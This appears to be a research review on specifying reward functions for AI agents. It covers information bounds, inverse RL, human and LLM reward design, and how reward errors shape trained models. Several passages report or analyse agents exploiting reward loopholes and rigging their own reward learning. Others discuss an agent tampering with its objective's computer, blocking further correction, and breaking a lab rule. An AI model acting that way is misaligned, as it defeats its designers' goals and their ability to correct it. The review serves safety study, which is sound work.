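The model also uses the *attainability* of an outcome, which is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can produce it. For example, if the owners have thrown a toy away, any outcome in which the robot puts it on the shelf has an attainability of 0. *Expected attainability* is an outcome's average attainability over all the environments the agent might face.

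### The lower bound

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that r* is independent of what the agent can attain. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

where p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. Bern(x) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For coins with probabilities a and b, it equals

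a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

With a threshold of 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂ 500 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 3.98 bits. If no outcome has an expected attainability above one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 4 million bits of information about r*, or half a megabyte. If the highest expected attainability is one in a trillion, the proxy must carry about half a terabyte.

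A simple case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose the agent may face any of a million equally likely situations, each with its own large set of attainable outcomes. One outcome in 1,000 is good, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The designer doesn't know which situation will arise, so to reach an expected reward of 0.5, the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in half of them. Identifying a good outcome takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so doing this half the time takes about 5 bits per situation. The designer doesn't have to specify in which half the proxy succeeds, which saves 1 bit per situation. That leaves about 4 bits for each of the million situations, and because rewards are independent, learning about one situation doesn't help the agent in another.

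Marklund and colleagues compare the message to a *contingency plan*. It works like a list of safe outcomes that the agent goes through until it finds one it can attain. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent has to try a million on average.

The bound grows in proportion to the length of this list, but it depends only weakly on how rare good outcomes are. The table shows the minimum for a threshold of 0.5:

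| V̄ + σ̄/2 | Attainability of one in a million | Attainability of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 kilobytes | 92 gigabytes |
| 0.001 | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 terabytes |

An annotator's choice between two recordings conveys at most 1 bit, so half a megabyte requires at least 4 million choices, which a large company could pay for. Half a terabyte would require at least 4 trillion, or about 500 from every person alive. The reward model also has to store the information. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 140 gigabytes, so it could not store half a terabyte however much it was trained.

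### Terabytes for a single outcome

For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, because each outcome is a history of prompts, data and logs. They also suggest that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, so the designer would have to send millions or billions of terabytes. For a million outcomes, that is about two trillion times the half megabyte calculated above.

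The gap comes from an assumption about how rare safe outcomes are. When V̄ + σ̄/2 is a small number ε, the divergence in Theorem 1 is roughly V† × log₂(1/ε). If ε is also the share of outcomes that are safe, log₂(1/ε) is the number of bits needed to identify some safe outcome. If one history in 1,000 is safe, picking a safe one takes only about 10 bits, however long the histories are, whereas writing out one particular history may well take a terabyte.

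Picking a safe history takes a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, only if the share of safe histories is 2 to the power of minus 8 trillion. The share would be that small if a safe history had to meet 8 trillion independent yes-or-no requirements, each of which a random history meets half the time. Marklund and colleagues offer the terabytes as an illustration and do not estimate the share. It could be extremely small, since most conceivable logs of a power grid are gibberish or describe blackouts. But a designer doesn't have to state every requirement separately, because a single rule that the voltage must stay within certain limits covers every second of the log.

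### When outcomes have something in common

Theorem 1 rules out such savings because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. A robot that learns that a room with the red cup on the shelf is good would learn nothing about the same room with a blue cup there. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation, and their Theorem 2 allows an extreme form of generalisation. The agent now knows how to sort outcomes into groups that share the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is the highest expected attainability of a group, where reaching any outcome in the group counts as success.

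This can make the bound much smaller. With 1,000 groups, the factor 1/p is at most 1,000, because every policy must lead to some group. Marklund and colleagues still think generalisation is unlikely to help enough. They consider deterministic environments and assume that, in any one environment, all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, and the factor stays in the millions or billions.

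This supposition is doubtful when outcomes are complete histories. Suppose a group contains every history in which the robot puts the toys away and nothing else important happens, whether or not it rains at three o'clock. On a dry day, the robot cannot attain any of the histories with rain, but it can still attain the group by attaining a dry one. If the group's expected attainability is 0.9, the bound in the earlier example falls from 4 million bits to between 4 and 5.

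The usefulness of this to a designer depends on how large the groups can be. All histories in a group must have the same reward, so a history in which the robot shuts the cat in the toy box belongs in a different group. Each such exception makes the groups smaller and harder to attain. Theorem 2 also assumes that the grouping is known, so it does not count the information an agent needs to learn which differences matter to people. It does not cover the more realistic case in which similar outcomes have similar but not identical rewards.

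In another model, the amount of communication needed also depends on the number of separate tasks. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers N agents, some of which may be human, that exchange messages until their estimates for each of M tasks differ by at most ε. In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles this bound, but having a thousand times as many tasks makes it a thousand times larger.

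### The other assumptions

Theorem 1 also assumes that what the agent can attain is statistically independent of what people want. This assumption is unlikely to hold in places that people have arranged for themselves. For example, a robot that finds labelled toy boxes can guess where the toys should go. But a link between reward and attainability can also make the designer's task harder, because bad outcomes may be easier to attain than good ones, just as breaking a vase is easier than making one.

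The agent in the theorem optimises perfectly. Marklund and colleagues prove that with weaker optimisation, a proxy that carries very little information can do better than V₀.

The designer needs a contingency plan only because the message is final. If the agent could first find out which of the million situations it is in and then consult the designer, the designer would have to identify a good outcome only for that situation, which takes about 10 bits instead of 4 million. Marklund and colleagues describe three ways to update the proxy during use: the designer comments on what the agent does, the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of, or the agent learns from the environment what the designer wants. They leave open when such updates would prevent a catastrophe. Asking helps only if the designer can judge the proposed outcome, which may be difficult if the outcome is a long history unlike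 anything people have seen.

### What demonstrations can establish in large environments

Research on inverse reinforcement learning measures the benefit of shared features by the number of demonstrations needed, rather than in bits. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies environments in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features.

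They first consider a learner that tries to find the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. They prove that the required number of samples of this behaviour grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the learner can observe what the demonstrator would do in any state it chooses. The number of states matters because the learner has to learn the demonstrator's policy, and would no longer matter if the learner already knew the complete policy.

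Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose an easier task, which is to test whether a candidate reward function is roughly compatible with the behaviour. They calculate the demonstrator's *shortfall*, meaning how much less the demonstrator earns under that function than the best policy would. In their example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and always eats the muffin. The last column adds the true reward that an agent would lose by maximising each candidate:

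| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Demonstrator's shortfall | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Candidate B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Candidate C | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |

None of the three candidates is in the feasible set, although A is nearly right and B reverses the person's preferences. The shortfall distinguishes A from B.

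Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment and then estimates the shortfall for any candidate. Apart from logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the demonstrations it needs is proportional to H³d/ε², where H is the number of steps in each demonstration, d is the number of known features of the environment, and ε is the accepted error. This expression does not include the number of states. If the environment has no known features, the number of states times the number of actions replaces d. With a million states and five actions, having 20 known features would reduce the bound by a factor of 250,000.

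Designers can also greatly reduce the exploration required if they can narrow the possible reward functions to a shortlist beforehand. Without features, testing every possible reward function requires more exploration than testing a few candidates, by a factor that grows with the number of states.

A practical test may still not find a safe reward function. Candidate C passes as easily as A, but an agent that maximises C serves soup, the worst option. The person only ever eats the muffin, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about soup. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that designers need other evidence, such as stated preferences, to choose between candidates with small shortfalls. They also describe their assumptions about features as too strong for many real applications.

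Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, extend the method to demonstrators who make mistakes. The rates match those for perfect demonstrators if the learner knows a range for how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. They also study a learner that cannot explore and must use a fixed set of recordings. For environments without features, their bound for this learner increases as the recordings cover the environment less well.

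A learner needs more demonstrations when some situations are rare, even if the demonstrator behaves perfectly. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers how many it needs to see every state the demonstrator visits. If there are S such states, and each appears in a demonstration with probability at least q, the chance of missing one after N demonstrations is at most S(1 − q)ᴺ. With 1,000 states and q = 0.001, about 10,000 demonstrations give at least a 95% chance of seeing them all. If q is one in a million, the formula gives about 10 million demonstrations for the same chance.

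*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its bound doesn't have to count every state in a large environment. It can instead count only the states reachable within 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain stronger results when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error itself. This holds even with infinitely many states. If the environment has no randomness and the demonstrator fits the model, the squared error is proportional to d/n, and they prove that no method can do much better.

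However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's measure counts errors more heavily the more strongly they affect the demonstrator's behaviour. If a feature barely affects the demonstrations, its weight in the reward function can be far from its true value while the measured error is small. For example, a robot might learn little about how much its owners value an heirloom that nobody ever moves. And if the features omit something the demonstrator cares about, more data only brings the estimate closer to the best approximation that the listed features allow.

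### What pretraining may already supply

These savings depend on having the right features, which designers may not have to write by hand. A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which a neural network learns to predict large amounts of text. That text is full of praise, complaints and advice, so it contains a great deal of information about what people value. The lower bound in Theorem 1 still applies, but this text counts as part of the message, so people have already written much of it and the designer may only need to add a little. Barnett's argument that language models already judge ordinary moral questions well supports the same conclusion.

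*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. The paper defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and measures how much a pretrained model reduces that length. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to perform strongly at mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Tests on checkpoints from different stages of training showed that after pretraining alone, strong performance was possible but often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while after further training, less than a kilobyte was enough.

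These results show that a short message can draw on a large store of knowledge. But the tasks did not involve specifying human values, and a program that performs well on a benchmark may not give a reward function that withstands strong optimisation. The drop from gigabytes to less than a kilobyte also overstates the reduction in what developers had to supply, because they provided some of the missing information in the further training.

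Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* would make the designer's task even easier. According to this hypothesis, a wide range of learners would arrive at many of the concepts people use, because those concepts summarise the parts of the world that are useful for predicting the rest. If this is true of the concepts behind human values, an AI system may already have concepts that closely match ours, and the designer would only have to indicate which ones matter.

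Suppose a system has a million such concepts, and the true reward function is a weighted sum of 100 of them. Selecting the 100 concepts takes about 1,470 bits, and giving each a 16-bit weight takes another 1,600. The whole message would fit into 400 bytes, while a table with a separate entry for every possible outcome could be too large to store anywhere.

The hypothesis could be true of trees and chairs but not of dignity or fairness, which different people understand differently. Even where it holds, a short message has to distinguish the right concept from similar ones. In a system that has concepts of both happiness and high ratings, specifying either takes about the same number of bits, and Wentworth expects training on ratings to select high ratings.

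## How the search can make the outcome worse

Searching for a better reward function can leave designers with a worse one than they started with, or one they trust too much.

### Trial and error by hand

Most designers find reward functions by trial and error. They write one, train an agent with it, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

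The same researchers gave 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward function for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

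Participants could have used a correct reward function from the start by giving 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 for any other step. Every algorithm on offer could learn from this function. Yet 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties, and 53% submitted a function that failed to express the task in at least one layout of the grid.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose rewards of 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that goes back and forth can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10 points. It then loses 9 points on the way back to the water and gains at most 2.7 on the way to the food. The round trip earns less than 4 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Standing at the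 water and drinking earns about 0.3 per step, so the agent never eats.

Most participants (83%) chose rewards by comparing how good the states were, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. This resembles the mistake with the cupboard, where the owners rewarded an intermediate step and the robot stayed there.

A reward function can also work well with one learning algorithm or setting and badly with another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted by the paper's test. The test counted participants as overfitting if a function they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a function that kept an agent from being hungry for about 138,000 of its training steps, and submitted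 one that did so for only about 1,000 steps with the same algorithm.

This test is easy to fail because "much better" meant a lead of 20,000 steps out of a million, and participants tried about four functions each. Someone who picked one at random would often have failed too. The paper's computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by the results. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, and the rankings for two learning rates had a correlation of 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

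This evidence all comes from one small grid, and many real tasks lack a simple correct reward that an agent can learn from. On this grid, though, most participants would have done better to stop at the first reward function that matched the task.

### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 reads the code of a simulated environment and writes candidate reward functions. Eureka trains an agent with each candidate, and GPT-4 uses the results to revise the most promising ones. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards were as good as those designed by human experts in 83% of 29 environments.

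Many of the candidate reward functions are bad. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined the functions that Eureka and a later system, URDP, wrote for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. Agents exploited 10.4% of Eureka's functions and 4.7% of URDP's, scoring well while failing the task. Another 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's gave the agents nothing useful to learn from. One task was to open a pair of scissors. The language model added a reward for openness, and the agent held the scissors slightly open to keep collecting it.

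Yang and colleagues were testing a rival method, and their percentages describe candidate functions, not the ones these systems finally select. Eureka can discard a function like the one for the scissors because it also measures whether the agent completes the task, but somebody has to supply that measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka cannot define good performance for itself. *RDA* (2026) says that Eureka's revisions rely only on summary statistics for each part of the reward, and proposes a system that also examines recordings of the agent's behaviour.

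Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, compared agents trained with and without rewards written by a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows average success rates for four puzzles on a grid. "Refined" means that the model could revise its function up to three times after short trial runs:

| Task | No added reward | First attempt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
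| Fetch a key and open a door | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| Find a key in a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64% | 38% | 54% |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% |

The search helped a great deal in the first two tasks, where an agent rarely reaches the goal by chance. In the other two, the agents did better without it, although results varied widely between runs. One reward function for the door puzzle gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

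An automatic check warned the model about reward hacking whenever an agent scored well but rarely succeeded. This check failed for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, because the task has no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The model received a false warning in every round and removed useful parts of its reward function. The final agents had an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes. Most of this gap came from the training time the search used, since correcting the false warnings did not close it.

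Wang and colleagues trained all their agents with one algorithm, so their results do not show whether functions selected by a language model overfit as the participants' functions did.

### Choosing the best-looking candidate

A search that compares many candidates tends to pick one that looks better than it is. Suppose each candidate reward function has a true quality Q, and a test gives it a score of Q + E, where E is a measurement error. Let both be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate with a high score probably has both high quality and a lucky error. Its expected quality is

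E[Q | score] = score × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²) = score / 2

where σ_Q and σ_E are the two standard deviations. The best score among 10 candidates averages about 2.2, so the winner's true quality is about 1.1. Among 1,000 candidates, the best score averages about 4.6 and the winner's quality about 2.3. The winner always looks twice as good as it is, but it is still far better than a random candidate, whose expected quality is 0. Searching more widely helps, even though the gap between appearance and reality grows from 1.1 to 2.3.

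The search helps more when more of the variation in scores reflects real differences between reward functions. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. In the door puzzle, they attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of function, so a short trial could pick out a good one. Choosing among three candidates raised average success from 58% to 92%. In Hopper, the choice of function explained only about 7% of the variation. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a high score is strong evidence of a good reward function in the door puzzle and weak evidence in Hopper.

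Errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare, can remove the gain completely. Keep the same distribution of true quality, but suppose that the error is always above 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x. The expected true quality of the winner is then:

| Number of candidates | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
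| 100 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.002 |

Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is usually in the hundreds or thousands. True quality rarely exceeds 3, so it has almost no influence on which candidate wins. A search through 1,000 candidates therefore does worse than a search through 10, even though the winning score is very high. The dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth covers the opposite case, in which extremely high values were more common than extremely large errors.

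Even so, the winner in this model is no worse than a candidate picked at random. The search does harm if bad candidates tend to have larger errors, or if the designers believe the score and so give the agent more freedom. Designers can guard against the second danger by checking the winner with a different test, whose error played no part in the selection. Repeating the same test would not help if the error comes from a flaw in the test itself, and an agent trained to score well may search for such flaws on its own.

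### Growing surer of the wrong reward

More evidence can also make a learner more confident in a mistake. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye. The shopper never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

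Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that the shopper prefers flashy packets or good value, and assumes that people choose the packet they prefer 90% of the time. After seeing the shopper buy one flashy packet, it is 90% sure that the shopper prefers them. After three such purchases, the odds are 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, so it is more than 99.8% sure. If the robot knew that the shopper saw only one packet each time, it would learn nothing from these purchases and would remain at 50%. Observing more shopping trips makes the robot's belief worse because it wrongly treats each purchase as a choice between packets.

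Freedman and colleagues call the options a person chooses from the *choice set*. They tested several kinds of wrong assumptions about the choice set in simulated grids, where a robot inferred a reward function from a person's route around lava. The robot was typically overconfident when it overlooked some of the person's options but the best route was available to both. When the robot assumed the person had more options than they did, as in the shop, and the person lacked the best one, the robot was more often underconfident. The result of the peanut calculation is therefore possible but not typical.

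The largest losses came when only the robot considered the best route and the person also considered routes that the robot left out. The person's choice could then be the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person wanted the opposite of what they really wanted. The average regret was about 2.1 in this case, compared with 0.2 or less in the other combinations. But the median regret was still 0, so a few very large losses account for the high average.

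These grids had only a few features, and Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the choice sets at random instead of modelling real human blind spots. They advise assuming that people have many options, since overestimating people's options tended to do less damage than underestimating them.

### Agents that steer their own reward learning

In the examples so far, the agent cannot influence what the designers learn. But if it keeps learning its reward function while it acts, its actions can affect what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the parent's answer. The child earns 10 points by becoming a banker if that is the right career, but only 1 point by becoming a doctor if that is the right one.

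If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. A child who maximises the final reward will ask the mother. The child will do this even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 point whichever career is right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. The child thus accepts a loss under both reward functions to end up with the easier one.

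Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. It is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will learn. In symbols, the sum

Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

has to be the same for every policy π, where h is a complete history and P(R | h) is the probability the process gives to reward function R after that history. The same must hold from any later point in the episode. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover these facts but not change them.

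Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. Each career then has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the career depends on which parent the child asks. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer.

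An agent's influence over its reward function can be harmful even if it doesn't bias the result on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a coin toss that decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its reward function so that it earns a point for losing. Each colour's victory still has a 50% chance of becoming its goal, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will choose the reversal.

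They also trained agents in a small grid where one square held money and another a stethoscope. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". An agent that asked neither parent remained evenly split between the two careers, so it valued the money at half the banker's reward, which was still more than the doctor's full reward. It learned to avoid the parents and go straight to the money. By its own calculation it earned 4.9 points, but under the reward function that either parent would have confirmed, it earned −0.1. Going to the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9 under that same function.

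One remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues compare two instructions. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on. In the tests, agents given the second instruction did not manipulate their learning.

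The remedy requires designers to decide in advance what counts as asking a parent, or as a note that someone would have written. It also conflicts with a common safety measure, which is to let people correct an AI system over time. Grace and Christiano rely on such correction, but Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. The experiments show that an agent can have a reason to interfere with its own correction even if nobody gave it that goal. However, these agents had a simple problem and learned through many repetitions how their reward would change, so the results do not show that present systems manipulate their trainers.

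### Near misses that are worse than wide ones

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* that a nearly correct reward function could be far worse than a completely wrong one. An AI system that only maximizes paperclips has little reason to create beings that can suffer. A system with almost human values might aim to create conscious beings but be mistaken about what is good for them, and could fill the world with beings in terrible conditions. On this view, moving closer to the true reward function can increase the danger before reducing it.

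In Yudkowsky's thesis, a near miss loses almost everything of value, which would leave a future that is neither good nor bad. Tomasik has in mind a future that is worse than an empty one. His argument depends on how often a failed attempt to give a system human values would produce great suffering. It also assumes that systems with unrelated goals would produce less, which could be false if they found it useful to simulate minds or run large populations of them.

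The simplest way the search can make the outcome worse is by getting the sign of the reward function wrong. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a reward function is "essentially a one-bit change" and leads to the worst possible optimised outcome. But it also says that small changes usually have small effects, and predicts that a substantial share of realistic approximations will turn out well.

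*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers would normally have expected gibberish, but the bug also affected a penalty for departing from the original model, and the text remained fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

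The incident supports part of Tomasik's argument. A reward function with no connection to human judgement would probably have produced meaningless text. The reversed one contained accurate information about the raters' judgements, so it produced the kind of text they had marked as worst. The better a reward function represents what people love and hate, the more harm reversing it can do. A robot that maximises the opposite of a crude tidiness score leaves toys on the floor, but one that maximises the opposite of everything its owners value would do much worse.

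The reversed-sign bug is weaker evidence about how likely near misses are. We can't estimate a rate from one reported bug, because nobody has counted the training runs in which the sign was right. The reversed reward is also close to the original only in its code. The EPIC distance, which compares the rewards themselves, puts exact opposites as far apart as possible. The bug also affected everything the model wrote, so anyone who read a few samples would have noticed it, and the researchers could then correct the code without the model being able to stop them.

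Tomasik's more worrying cases are partial errors, such as a system that treats most people well but is wrong about which beings can suffer. A few samples might not reveal such errors, and the OpenAI incident is no evidence of how often they occur. A learner can also get the sign wrong when the code is correct, as with the worst choice sets in Freedman and colleagues' tests or with Armstrong and Mindermann's backwards planner. Checking the code for bugs would not prevent this.

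How much a small chance of reversal matters depends on how bad the worst outcome is compared with the best. Suppose a nearly exact reward function is worth 100 if its sign is right, and using no such function is worth 0. If the reversed function is worth −100, designers lose on average only if the chance of reversal exceeds 50%. If it is worth −10,000, they lose on average if the chance exceeds about 1%. People who think extreme suffering is much worse than great happiness is good will therefore worry about even rare near misses.

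## How reward errors pass into trained models

Most of the results so far assume an agent that maximises whatever reward function its designers give it, but training may not produce such an agent. Training adjusts a model gradually in response to the rewards its behaviour receives, and the finished model may have habits and goals that differ from the reward function. If so, some errors in the reward never affect the model, while others may affect far more of its behaviour than the designers expected.

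### Seeking high grades or acting on habits

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He criticises approaches in which designers write an objective that captures what people want, train an AI system on it, and get the system to care only about that objective. Suppose such an approach succeeds, and the objective is an expert's estimate of how many diamonds a plan would produce. The system then aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, and will make diamonds only if no other plan gets a higher estimate. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this kind have loopholes unrelated to what their designers meant to measure, because there are so many possible plans and a superintelligent system would search for the loopholes.

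Two versions of the tidying robot, both trained with the camera's reward, illustrate the alternative. One learns to predict the camera's score and always carries out the plan with the highest prediction. The other learns a habit of taking any toy it sees on the floor to the toy's box. Both then move to a house with a large sofa. The first robot soon works out that hiding toys is quicker. The second picks up toys as before. It may put some in the wrong box, but it doesn't look for mistakes in the camera's scoring, because the score plays no part in its decisions.

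Turner compares a reward function to a chisel, which need not look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat helps teach the dog the trick, although the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws.

The mathematics of a common family of training methods fits this description. After each action, a *policy-gradient* method changes the model's parameters θ by

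learning rate × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(action | state)

The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. A reward above the average moves θ in that direction, and a reward below the average moves it in the opposite direction. The reward function therefore affects the model only through actions it has tried. Suppose the robot trains for 10,000 days. If it hides toys on one day in a thousand, it will do so about ten times, even without the extra points making hiding more common. If it hides toys on one day in a million, there is a 99% chance that it never does so in training, in which case the camera's error has no effect on it.

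Researchers have not found an objective that a powerful optimiser could safely maximise, even for producing diamonds or duplicating a single strawberry. Turner infers that the difficulty lies in robust grading itself, because such simple goals should have been easier if the complexity of human values were the main obstacle. If an objective runs on a real computer, an agent can also raise the objective's output by altering the computer. A penalty for tampering may not help. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point per step honestly has a return of 100. If it instead loses 10 points per step for the five steps it takes to tamper, and then gives itself 10 points per step forever, its return is about 902.

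Turner's other evidence comes from people, whose brains also learn from reward signals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising those signals. Turner thinks that past rewards shaped the soldier's loyalty, which he then came to value for its own sake. He contrasts this with a medical case from 1986, in which a woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain found that she could give herself pleasure by pressing the button that controlled it. For two years she neglected her family, her hygiene and her health to keep pressing it. In Turner's view, the only human-compatible values we know of exist because people did not adopt their reward signals as their goal. He guesses that this is about one bit of evidence against the plans he criticises, which would double the odds that they are mistaken.

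This argument does not show that good habits are easy to produce. Turner thinks the central unsolved problem is predicting what a model will learn from its rewards, and he doubts anyone will have a precise theory in time. He also accepts that in some tasks, such as chess, where a program can check the result exactly, designers should simply reward the outcome they want.

### Errors that training does meet

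Critics reply that a reward function still has to be right in every situation the agent reaches during training. As the robot learns, it will encounter situations its owners never considered. A toy may roll behind a curtain, and the robot will then get a point from the camera. Nobody had to search through every possible plan to find this error, because the toys and curtains were in the same room. After earning points this way a few times, the robot may develop a habit of putting toys behind curtains.

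Turner answers that this is a much smaller demand than robust grading. If the robot meets 2,000 of the living room's million states in training, its owners need sensible rewards only in those 2,000 states, rather than a function that correctly grades every plan a superintelligent agent could invent.

How much smaller the demand is depends on what else the same rewards could teach the agent. Turner discusses an example in a dialogue with a simulated Evan Hubinger, which the real Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of his views. An agent runs through mazes with a gold coin at the end, while a person watches through a window and presses a reward button when the agent reaches the coin. The agent could later fool this person by covering the window with a screen, but if it has already learned to want gold coins, it has no reason to. The simulated Hubinger agrees in principle but expects that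 in practice designers would need more rewards to stop the agent from also learning to want silver coins, and perhaps to discourage it from deceiving the person during training.

Paul Christiano, whose description of the two-step plan prompted Turner's essay, also doesn't require the reward function to be exact. He told Turner that, in the states the agent can reach, the reward only has to track what people want closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. This is still a strong requirement, because a capable agent may predict such differences better than its designers can.

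The timing of errors also matters. Turner thinks rewards in early and middle training matter most, since a very capable system that did not want to change could find a way to block further updates. After that, neither errors nor corrections in the reward would change its values much, whether those values were good or bad.

Even a correct reward can change a model's motivations in the wrong way. Turner imagines an AI system that cares about people and must not leave its laboratory without permission. During a test, it leaves because it believes somebody outside will die unless it goes at once. The designers penalise it for breaking the rule. The penalty weakens whatever led to the decision, including the system's concern for the dying person. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends on why it acted, and the reward function contains no information about that.

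### Agents that learn mostly by reinforcement

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks that reward design remains central for agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes agents that choose plans with a learned *value function*, which estimates the future reward of each plan. Training repeatedly moves these estimates towards the rewards the agent receives. If each experience closes a tenth of the remaining gap between estimate and reward, ten experiences close about 65% of it and fifty close more than 99%. An agent that encounters a reward error often enough will therefore judge plans as the faulty reward function does, and will exploit the error. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting.

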